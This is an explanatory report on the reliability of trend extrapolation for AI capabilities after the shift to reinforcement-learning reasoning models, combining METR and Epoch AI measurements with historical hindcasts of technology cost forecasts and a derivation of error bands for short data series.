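# How far to trust trend extrapolation for a new AI training regime with little data

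## What is being extrapolated, and why are the data few?

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by assuming that a measured rate of change will continue. People have long applied it to the price of solar panels and the number of transistors on a chip, and they now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to estimate when systems will reach a stated level of ability. The relevant data are few because the training regime, meaning the dominant way of turning computing power ("compute") into capability, changed in late 2024. A trend line through older models may describe a process that no longer drives progress, and a forecaster who starts the line at the change has little more than two years of data.

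### Exponential trends and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Take something that starts at 10 and doubles every six months: it reaches 20, 40, 80 and, after two years, 160. On an ordinary chart the early values all lie close to zero and the last ones rise steeply, which makes it hard to see whether the growth is steady. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a straight line is easy to extend with a ruler. In symbols,

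$$y(t)=y_0\,e^{\mu t}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ln y(t)=\ln y_0+\mu t .$$

The slope μ is the drift, the average change per year in the natural logarithm of the quantity. The doubling time equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by μ. In the example, the doubling time is half a year, so μ is 0.693 / 0.5 = 1.386 per year, and the quantity grows by a factor of e^1.386 = 4 each year.

A small error in the estimated slope produces a larger forecast error the further ahead one forecasts. Suppose the true doubling time in the example is eight months, but the forecaster has estimated six. For three years out, the forecast predicts six doublings, a factor of 64, but the quantity has doubled only four and a half times, a factor of about 23. The forecast is almost three times too high.

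### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute

Pretraining means training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text, which gives the model a broad base of knowledge. According to a primer on reasoning models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, people who spoke of scaling up AI usually meant scaling up this stage. More compute in pretraining had improved performance with some regularity, and forecasters could measure the improvement across several generations of models.

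In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes many attempts at tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for the final answer, not for the steps. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this phase of R1's training cost about $1 million, at a time when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Spending on the new regime therefore started small and had a lot of room to grow.

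A convenient starting date for the new regime is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI presented its model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a demanding American school mathematics exam, where GPT-4o had solved 12%. It also reports that performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, which is a good reason not to assume that the old slope holds in the new regime. Epoch AI dates a speed-up to April 2024 in its own capability index and to October 2024 in the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, so the capability data do not break neatly at o1's release.

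Inference compute is the computation that a trained model uses to answer, and it grows with the length of the model's reasoning. In the o1 results, the same model scored 74% on the exam with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Epoch AI later estimated how much of the gains of another reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came from the new training and how much from longer thinking. It found a roughly even split, though from little data. A reasoning model's score thus depends on both training compute and inference compute, and a trend in scores can continue or stall because of either.

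### How forecasters measure capability

Two measures recur in forecasts of AI progress. METR's task time horizon is the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. To get one, METR has skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results,

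$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}},$$

where t is the human time and a and b are fitted numbers. The 50% horizon is the t at which the curve crosses one half, which is e^(a/b). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. Nor does it mean a coin toss on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

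The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses a different problem, which is that a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) tends to saturate within one to three years. After that, all good models score near the top, and the scores no longer show further progress. The index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that were tested on several benchmarks to work out which ones are harder. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. It is linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should count the same anywhere on it, and forecasters plot it without taking logarithms. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the task time horizon.

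A single number for general capability leaves out a lot. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard for an employee.

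### Three kinds of series

Forecasters speak of "the trend" in RLVR when they may have any of three quite different series in mind.

A calendar series tracks the best models over time. Each data point is the release date and score of a model that set a record when it was released. Epoch AI lists four record-setting reasoning models in the regime's first seven months: o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. If records have continued at about that pace, the series has between ten and twenty points by December 2026. METR's series is of similar size. Its January 2026 revision used 14 models, 11 of which were the best available when released, and METR (2026) included versions of GPT-4 from well before the regime. Even twenty points would overstate the evidence, because neighbouring models often share a developer, training data and sometimes the same pretrained base, and the whole series spans just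 over two years.

A within-run series follows a single model during training. Each data point is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, with its test score and the compute used so far. A run of 5,000 training steps with a test every 100 steps yields 50 points, so a laboratory can have dozens for each run, though outsiders see only the few curves that companies publish. The chart that accompanied o1 is a within-run series, with compute rather than dates on its horizontal axis. Each checkpoint is a slightly altered copy of the one before, trained on the same problems with the same recipe, so a smooth curve through 50 of them is evidence about only one run.

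An across-models series compares finished models trained with different amounts of compute, so each model supplies only one data point. This series would be the most useful for judging what the next, larger investment will achieve, but it has by far the fewest points. For RLVR, outsiders probably have at best a handful of usable points for any one developer. In 2025, Epoch AI wanted to express the benefit of reasoning training as an equivalent amount of extra pretraining, which required a curve of performance against pretraining compute for each model family. It had too few points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini. Figures for reinforcement learning compute alone are even harder to find.

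Some of the existing data points are hard to interpret. Measuring what reasoning training added requires a comparison with the same model without it, but it is unclear whether o3 was built on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, was trained partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, so it already has some of what reasoning training added.

The choice of series matters because converting a slope per unit of compute into a slope per year requires an assumption about how fast compute grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to some score. While compute grows tenfold a year, the score rises by 10 points a year. If compute then only doubles each year, the score rises by about 3 points a year, even though the relation between compute and performance hasn't changed. Better algorithms can also raise the score over time without extra compute. A smooth curve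 from within a single training run therefore cannot, by itself, support a claim about where AI will be in 2028.

### Point forecasts, error bands and what can go wrong

A point forecast gives one future value, while a forecast with an error band gives a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. Cotra (2026) gives both in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon on record was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a point forecast of 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, and put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40. The range from 15 to 40 hours is a 60% error band. It makes the forecaster accountable in a way that the single number does not, because about six in ten outcomes should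 fall inside such bands over many forecasts.

By early March METR had already measured a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, this interval and Cotra's band imply almost the same standard deviation, a factor of 1.8 or 1.9 in either direction. METR was therefore about as uncertain about the horizon of an existing model as Cotra had been about that of a model nearly a year away.

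Three things can make an extrapolated trend wrong: noise, fitting the wrong curve, and a change in what drives the trend.

Noise comes from the measurements as much as from the models. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR revised its tasks, although the model hadn't changed. Correcting a curve-fitting mistake later lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less (METR, 2026). Errors that shift every model's horizon by the same factor are fairly harmless, since they move the trend line up or down without changing its slope. This may be why *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every treatment of the human times, while accounting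 for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. Errors that mainly affect the newest models do change the slope, and METR finds those models the hardest to measure. Its January suite gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, yet *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

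Even if every data point were exact, an extrapolation could still fail because it used the wrong curve. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early part, and METR points out that tiny differences in that part can produce very different ceilings. The unit of measurement can also change a curve's shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. In METR's January figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 60, so the best models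 crossed the easy stretch at about the time the new regime began, and some of the steepness in those years may come from the unit of measurement.

A trend can also change because its causes change, and then the forecast is wrong even if the curve was right and the data were exact. RLVR works best where answers are easy to check, so gains in code and mathematics may not carry over to work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in METR's November tests useful. A change of causes can also speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI now speeds up the research that produces it. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential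 RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the difference. Outsiders cannot check this closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A forecaster who accepts the finding has to restart the trend line in October 2025, which leaves about a year of data.

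## How wrong have past extrapolations of technology trends been?

A forecaster with one or two years of AI data has almost nothing to test a trend line on. Other technologies have much longer records, which researchers have used for hindcasting. They make a forecast as if from a past date, using only the data up to then, and compare it with what followed. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit nearly any set of old points closely and may still badly miss the next one.

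### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six previously proposed laws of technological progress. It uses 10 to 39 years of yearly data for each of 62 technologies in chemicals, energy, computer hardware and a few other fields, and measures progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as one transistor.

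Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, so applying it is plain trend extrapolation. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles, and a variant lags production by a year. Goddard's law uses annual production instead, on the theory that savings come from the scale of the factory. The last two laws each use two predictors. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus combined time and cumulative production.

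For each technology and each possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted every law to the earlier data, forecast all the later years and recorded the errors. They soon dropped the Nordhaus law because its forecasts were erratic and often far off, even though it had fitted past data well. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a regression can hardly separate their effects. The other five laws yielded 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law a close second. Goddard's law did worse at short lead times (the lead time, τ, is the number of years ahead being forecast), and the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones.

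The errors grew with lead time in a regular way. On average,

$$\sqrt{\left|\log_{10}\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}}\right|}\approx a+b\,\tau ,$$

with τ in years, a between 0.16 and 0.19, and b between 0.024 and 0.028, depending on the law. Nagy and colleagues give the growth as 2.5% a year, which is easy to misread as a miss of 25% after ten years. The 2.5% refers to the square root of a logarithm. With a = 0.175 and b = 0.025, the typical miss comes to about 10% after one year, 50% after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty.

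Nagy and colleagues found that forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium, whose costs change slowly, were among the easiest to forecast. For household solar power, forecasts from data up to 2009 had an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030. All five laws allow progress to continue indefinitely, so the comparison doesn't test S-shaped curves that flatten out.

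### Forecasting from six years of data

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether a forecaster can know the size of the error in advance. They took 66 technologies, most of them from the same database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their forecasts start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change over the previous five years (a window of m = 5, which requires six data points). The average depends only on the first and last of the six points because the values in between cancel out. They chose such a short window to get many tests, and did not expect it to give the best forecasts.

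Applying the rule from every possible starting year yields 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 extend at most 20 years ahead. These amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their data and long series supply a disproportionate share of the forecasts. Based on the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, American milk alone supplies about a fifth of them, and the five longest series (milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors and memory chips) supply about half. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets with the same structure as the real one and checked whether the real errors resembled the simulated ones.

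The raw errors differ enormously between technologies. The volatility (K), the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the trend, was about 2% for milk and a factor of 2.3 for DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the volatility in its own five-year window and by a term that grows with lead time. The scaled errors for all technologies and lead times roughly followed one distribution, Student's t, which looks like a bell curve with more weight in the extremes. A forecaster with a short series can therefore take the shape of the error band from other technologies and use the series itself to estimate only the slope and the volatility. The size of the errors was predictable, but it can be very large for a volatile technology.

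Farmer and Lafond had to make one adjustment to match the observed errors. A plain random walk with drift, in which each year's shock is permanent but doesn't affect the next year's shock, predicts mean squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. They closed the gap by assuming positive autocorrelation, which means that part of each shock carries over into the following year, so good years tend to come in runs. A forecaster with only five changes to go on easily mistakes such a run for the trend. The share that carries over, θ, had to be 0.63 to match the errors. A value of 0.25 failed their statistical test, and zero failed it badly.

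Yet estimating θ from the cost series themselves gives about 0.25 on average. The higher value probably also compensates for other sources of error, such as slopes that change over time. Farmer and Lafond concede that their series are too short to determine whether the model is correctly specified.

They also varied the length of the window and found that errors shrank as it grew, up to 16 changes, the longest window they tested on a reasonable number of series. The errors shrank about as fast as they would if each technology's slope and volatility had never changed, so for these technologies, including older data improved the forecasts. Someone who discards the early part of an AI series loses accuracy and needs a good reason to do so, though a new training regime may well be one.

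Progress was somewhat slower than forecast at long lead times. This bias was statistically significant only beyond 11 years, and few data series are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels started from a 2013 cost of $0.82 per watt of capacity and assumed a continued decline of 10% a year, which gives about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, so the forecast was roughly 30% too high after adjusting for inflation. That is very good for a ten-year forecast, but the 95% error band allowed for a factor of about four in either direction, so a much larger error would also have fallen within it.

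### Time trends and experience curves

Wright's law also goes by the name of the experience curve. In symbols,

$$\ln(\text{cost})=\text{constant}+\omega\,\ln(\text{cumulative production}),$$

where ω is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.38, so that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23%. The usual interpretation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If that is right, progress depends on effort, and a time trend works only as long as the effort keeps growing at its old pace.

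Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts of Farmer and Lafond for 51 of the 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They gave the experience curve the true future production, which no real forecaster knows. Even with this large advantage, it did only slightly better than the time trend. When one method forecast too high, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

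The reason is that production itself tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, the experience curve turns into a time trend with slope

$$\mu=\omega r .$$

For solar panels, r was 0.318 a year, and −0.380 × 0.318 gives −0.121, which matches the slope that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Booms and slumps in production barely show in a total that includes all earlier years. By their formula, if output grows by 10% a year, cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as annual output does, so it adds little to a forecast based on time alone.

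Not every study has found a tie between the experience curve and a time trend. Lafond and colleagues cite 2008 work by Alberth in which the experience curve was vastly superior, though Alberth measured lead times in doublings of production and they measured them in years. They also cite evidence against the experience curve from Magee and others, who found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation between cost and cumulative production well established but the causal link unproven.

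We can't tell the two laws apart using data from a period of steady growth, because their predictions differ only when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer show how much this can matter for solar electricity. Extrapolating its cost over time gives about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. But at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. With that slowdown, Wright's law gives a 2050 cost of $12–15. Calendar trends in AI also depend on how fast training compute grows, so accurate predictions during years of fast growth would be weak evidence that the trends will hold when growth is slower.

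### Experts, energy models and newer tests

Trend extrapolation looks better when compared with the alternatives. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The projections, from nine teams that build large models of energy, economy and climate, averaged a decline of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual decline was 15% a year, which reduces costs by 80% over a decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

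Way and colleagues put much of the blame on limits the modellers had set by hand, including floors below which costs could never fall. Solar costs fell below several of these floors. Way and colleagues' own hindcasts, which used the experience curve without floors, did reasonably well for solar, wind and batteries, with most later costs falling within the 95% bands. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, because the data series was short and volatile, but the bands were wide enough to allow for this. The hindcasts also used actual deployment, so they don't test how well the method works when future deployment is unknown.

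Experts have also done worse than trend lines. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Some forecasts came from four statistical models that predicted cost from either time or deployment, and others were ranges that other researchers had obtained by interviewing experts. The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the climate research centre where one of the researchers worked, the models' central forecasts were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies.

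Both methods, however, were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that policy and markets drove a structural change across the whole energy sector. If so, the five errors shared a cause and are closer to one independent error than to five, and a forecaster who had treated the technologies as independent would have been much too confident about the group as a whole. The same caution applies to AI benchmarks, which tend to rise together when a new training method arrives. The longest lead time was only ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

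Experts can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Recent speed can mislead in a different way, as it could have with wind power. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimated that, in the five years to about 2020, each doubling of experience cut the cost of onshore wind power by 35 to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. Most experts had not predicted this, and a forecaster extrapolating from those five years might have projected a much steeper decline.

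Baumgärtner and Farmer now expect the opposite. They split the investment cost of wind power into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper each year, and everything else, mainly installation, which has not become cheaper in almost three decades of data. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the total should fall more and more slowly, to about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to a floor of about $35. They think turbines became cheaper largely by becoming bigger, which made them harder to install.

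Farmer worked on both studies, which are compatible even though Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for floors. The earlier floors were guesses about a total, whereas the floor for wind follows from a measured component with a flat trend. The study that derived the wind floor tested it by withholding the latest data and forecasting them, and the forecasts matched what had happened. It did not test the global cost trends of solar and wind in the same way, because with only "two very short time series" any test "would be meaningless". It relied instead on the earlier hindcasts for many technologies.

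Tests on single technologies add little evidence. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison where an S-shaped curve gave the best forecasts for one welding technology and an automatically chosen time-series model gave the best forecasts for another. With so few cases, nobody could have known beforehand which method to pick.

### What the record leaves out

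The hindcasts cover technologies that kept improving and that someone thought worth recording. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excludes anything that failed early. Lafond and colleagues warn that their series come from published experience curves and probably have "a strong sample bias". They suspect the same bias in the old rule of thumb that costs fall by 20% with every doubling of production. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

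Farmer and Lafond also filtered their data by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies for lack of significant improvement. The 13 included nuclear power, whose cost had risen steeply, and crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and gas pipelines. Extrapolation doesn't necessarily fail on a flat series, and cane sugar was among the easiest products to forecast in the study by Nagy and colleagues. But Farmer and Lafond applied the filter to each complete series, so it used data from after the hindcasts' start dates, which a forecaster in the middle of a promising trend would not have. If a technology got cheaper for six years and then stalled for ten, extrapolation would have failed badly, but the filter may well have removed that technology from the sample.

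Farmer and Lafond checked how much their results depended on the choice of data by removing a random half of the 53 technologies, 10,000 times over. The errors grew with lead time in much the same way, so the result did not come from a few odd series. But the test cannot correct for how the 53 were selected. They also point out that their data are crude. A television set of 1980 is not the same product as one of 1950, and better units would probably have made the forecasts more accurate.

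The products are also far from AI. Of the 53 series, 39 are for chemicals and metals, and many of those come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The median technology improved by about 7% a year. Only transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing had a slope steeper than 12%. DNA sequencing was the steepest, with a drift of 0.84 a year in logarithms. METR's task time horizons double almost twice a year, which is a drift above 1 and faster than anything in the sample. Among the sampled technologies, faster progress went with greater volatility. The comparison is loose, since the hindcasts used costs and METR measures what a model can do. Still, applying the common error distribution to AI means extrapolating beyond the range of speeds on which anyone has tested it.

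Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear trend breaks, and their hindcasts ran straight through them, so the measured errors already include the effect of breaks. They argue that breaks are not "so large and so common" as to make forecasting impossible. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extrapolation because trends sometimes change, but it holds only for breaks about as frequent and as large as those in the sample, and the filter probably removed some of the worst. The errors are also averaged over all starting dates, most of which were not close to a break. Someone who extrapolates RLVR starts right after one, with a slope estimated entirely from the first years of the new regime.

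Breaks can also speed progress up. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of space launch costs, applied a statistical test for structural breaks and found signs that the experience curve has been steeper since 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040.

With young technologies, forecasters also don't know which curve to extend. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that forecasts for electrolyzers differ materially even at the same assumed learning rate, depending on whether the forecaster assumes that experience with one type of electrolyzer, or in one region, lowers costs for the others. A forecaster who fits a trend to a mixture of AI tasks likewise makes an assumption, knowingly or not, about how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to the rest.

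When data are scarce, forecasters can ask experts about the technology itself instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and others published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, and the forecaster then uses the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. In a test, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. But the test covered concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, which are all known to have become much cheaper.

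## How wide should the error band be with few data points?

The hindcasts on 53 technologies showed that a forecaster can predict the typical size of an extrapolation error from the volatility K, the lead time τ and the window m. Farmer and Lafond derived the formula, and Baumgärtner and Farmer still used it in November 2026 to put error bands on their solar and wind power forecasts. The derivation shows why a young trend is so uncertain.

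### A misjudged slope and the shocks to come

Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity of interest. In a random walk with drift, each step adds the drift μ and a random shock n:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t .$$

The shocks are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. Nobody knows μ, so the forecaster estimates it as the average of the last m changes, written μ̂, and extends the latest value by that amount for τ steps:

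$$\hat\mu=\frac{y_t-y_{t-m}}{m},\qquad \hat y_{t+\tau}=y_t+\hat\mu\,\tau .$$

What actually happens is that y moves by μτ plus the sum of the next τ shocks. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error,

$$\mathcal E=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau}n_i .$$

The term on the left is the error from misjudging the slope, and it grows in proportion to the lead time. The sum on the right is over future shocks, so more past data cannot remove it.

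Each part has a simple variance. The sum contains τ independent shocks with variance K² each, so its variance is τK². The estimated slope is an average of m changes, which has variance K²/m, and multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The slope therefore contributes τ²K²/m. One part depends only on past shocks and the other only on future ones, so they are independent and their variances add up:

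$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal E)=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

Sampson had already obtained this result in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (1991).

Future shocks partly cancel, so their typical sum grows only with the square root of τ, whereas a wrong slope pushes the forecast in the same direction at every step, so its error grows in proportion to τ. The two parts of the variance, τ and τ²/m, are equal when τ = m, which means forecasting as far ahead as the data reach back. At a quarter of that distance the slope accounts for a fifth of the variance, and at twice the distance it accounts for two thirds. The shorter the series, the sooner uncertainty about the trend outweighs uncertainty about future shocks.

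All three numbers have to use the same time step. If the data are quarterly, a lead time of two years is τ = 8, and K is the standard deviation of quarterly changes.

### Estimating the volatility from the same data

If the forecaster knew K, the derivation could stop here. The error would follow a normal distribution, and 95% of outcomes would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast. But K also has to come from the m changes:

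$$\hat K^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=t-m}^{t-1}\bigl[(y_{i+1}-y_i)-\hat\mu\bigr]^2 .$$

The divisor is m − 1 because the average is computed from the same data, which leaves only m − 1 independent deviations. Statisticians call this number the degrees of freedom.

This estimate is poor when m is small. With four changes, the 95% interval for the true volatility runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. The main danger is underestimating the volatility, because four changes may happen to lie close together and make a volatile process look steady.

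The Student t distribution corrects for this. For normal shocks, (m − 1)K̂²/K² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom and is independent of the forecast error. Dividing a standard normal variable by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom gives Student's t, so

$$\frac{\mathcal E}{\hat K\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m}}\sim t(m-1).$$

The forecaster replaces the normal multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution* lists 3.182 for three degrees of freedom, 2.776 for four and 2.365 for seven. *Critical Points of the t-Distribution* lists 2.131 for 15 degrees of freedom, which is close to the normal value.

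A Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has variance ν/(ν − 2). With ν = m − 1, the expected squared error in units of the estimated volatility is

$$E\bigl[\mathcal E^2/\hat K^2\bigr]=\frac{m-1}{m-3}\;\tau\left(1+\frac{\tau}{m}\right).$$

The fraction in front is 3 for m = 4, 2 for m = 5 and only 1.15 for m = 16. At m = 3 the denominator is zero and the expectation is infinite, so a finite value requires at least four changes, or five data points. The raw error remains finite on average even for m = 3, but dividing it by K̂ causes a problem. Three changes are nearly equal often enough, making K̂ almost zero and the ratio enormous, that the average of the squared ratios never converges, however many forecasts one collects.

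Calculating a mean squared error in these units therefore requires at least five data points, though five are not enough for a good forecast. A 95% band is still possible with four data points, which give three changes. The multiplier is then 4.303, and at a lead time of four the band extends 13 estimated volatilities in either direction.

### Band widths by sample size

The half-width of the 95% band, the distance from the point forecast to either edge, is the Student t value times √(τ + τ²/m). The table gives this half-width in units of the estimated K, on a logarithmic scale and assuming no autocorrelation.

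| Lead time | m = 4 (5 data points) | m = 8 (9 data points) | m = 16 (17 data points) | m very large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 5.5 |

At a lead time of four, the error band from five data points is 2.3 times as wide as it would be with unlimited data. Uncertainty about the slope widens it from 3.9 to 5.5, and uncertainty about the volatility, K, widens it further to 9.0. The second increase is larger, and it is the one that outside knowledge can reduce. A forecaster with good reason to adopt a value of K from similar technologies could use 5.5 instead of 9.0 without collecting more data.

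Farmer and Lafond offer a rough guide to such values. Across their 53 technologies, a straight-line fit puts the volatility, K, at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement and accounts for 87% of the variation. A technology that improves by 0.10 a year in logarithms would have a K of about 0.10, and one that improves by 0.50 would have a K of about 0.40. They know of no prior reason for this relation, so it is better for checking an estimate than for replacing data. If a fast new trend seems to have almost no volatility after five points, luck is a likely explanation.

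The entries in the table are logarithms in units of K. To turn one into "a factor of", multiply it by K and raise e to the result:

$$\text{factor}=e^{\,(\text{table entry})\times \hat K}.$$

For solar panels, K is about 0.15. Multiplying the entry 9.0 by K gives 1.35, and e^1.35 is 3.9, so the outcome should fall between about a quarter of the forecast and four times the forecast. With unlimited data the factor would be 1.8 instead of 3.9. For a K of 0.5, which lies between the values for hard disks and DNA sequencing, the factor is 90 for the same entry and 7 with unlimited data. Because of the exponential, a shortage of data widens the band far more in a volatile field than in a calm one. Five data points on sodium prices are enough for a useful forecast four years ahead, but for a technology with K = 0.5 they give a band too wide for most purposes.

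The band is symmetric in logarithms but lopsided in ordinary units. For example, a forecast of 100 with an error factor of four has a band from 25 to 400. The point forecast is therefore a median, with half the probability on either side, rather than an average. Farmer and Lafond chose the median partly because it doesn't depend on the variance. With Student t errors on the logarithm, the upper tail is so heavy that the average in ordinary units is infinite.

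### When good years come in runs

So far the shocks have been independent, an assumption that the hindcasts ruled out. In the model that matched them, part of each shock carries over into the next step:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1}.$$

Here v is a series of independent shocks and θ is the share of each shock that carries over to the next year. At θ = 0.63, the value that matched the errors, the correlation between one year's change and the next is 0.45. This correlation produces runs of good or bad years, which increase both parts of the forecast error. Past runs distort the estimated slope more than isolated shocks would, and future runs take the series further from its trend.

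The forecaster makes the same point forecast as before, but replaces τ + τ²/m, which Farmer and Lafond call A, with A*/(1 + θ²), where

$$A^*=(1+\theta)^2A-2\theta\left(1+\frac{A}{m}\right).$$

For long lead times and long series, this approaches a simple multiple of the old variance, which Lafond and colleagues use as a shortcut:

$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}=\frac{1.63^2}{1+0.63^2}\approx 1.9 .$$

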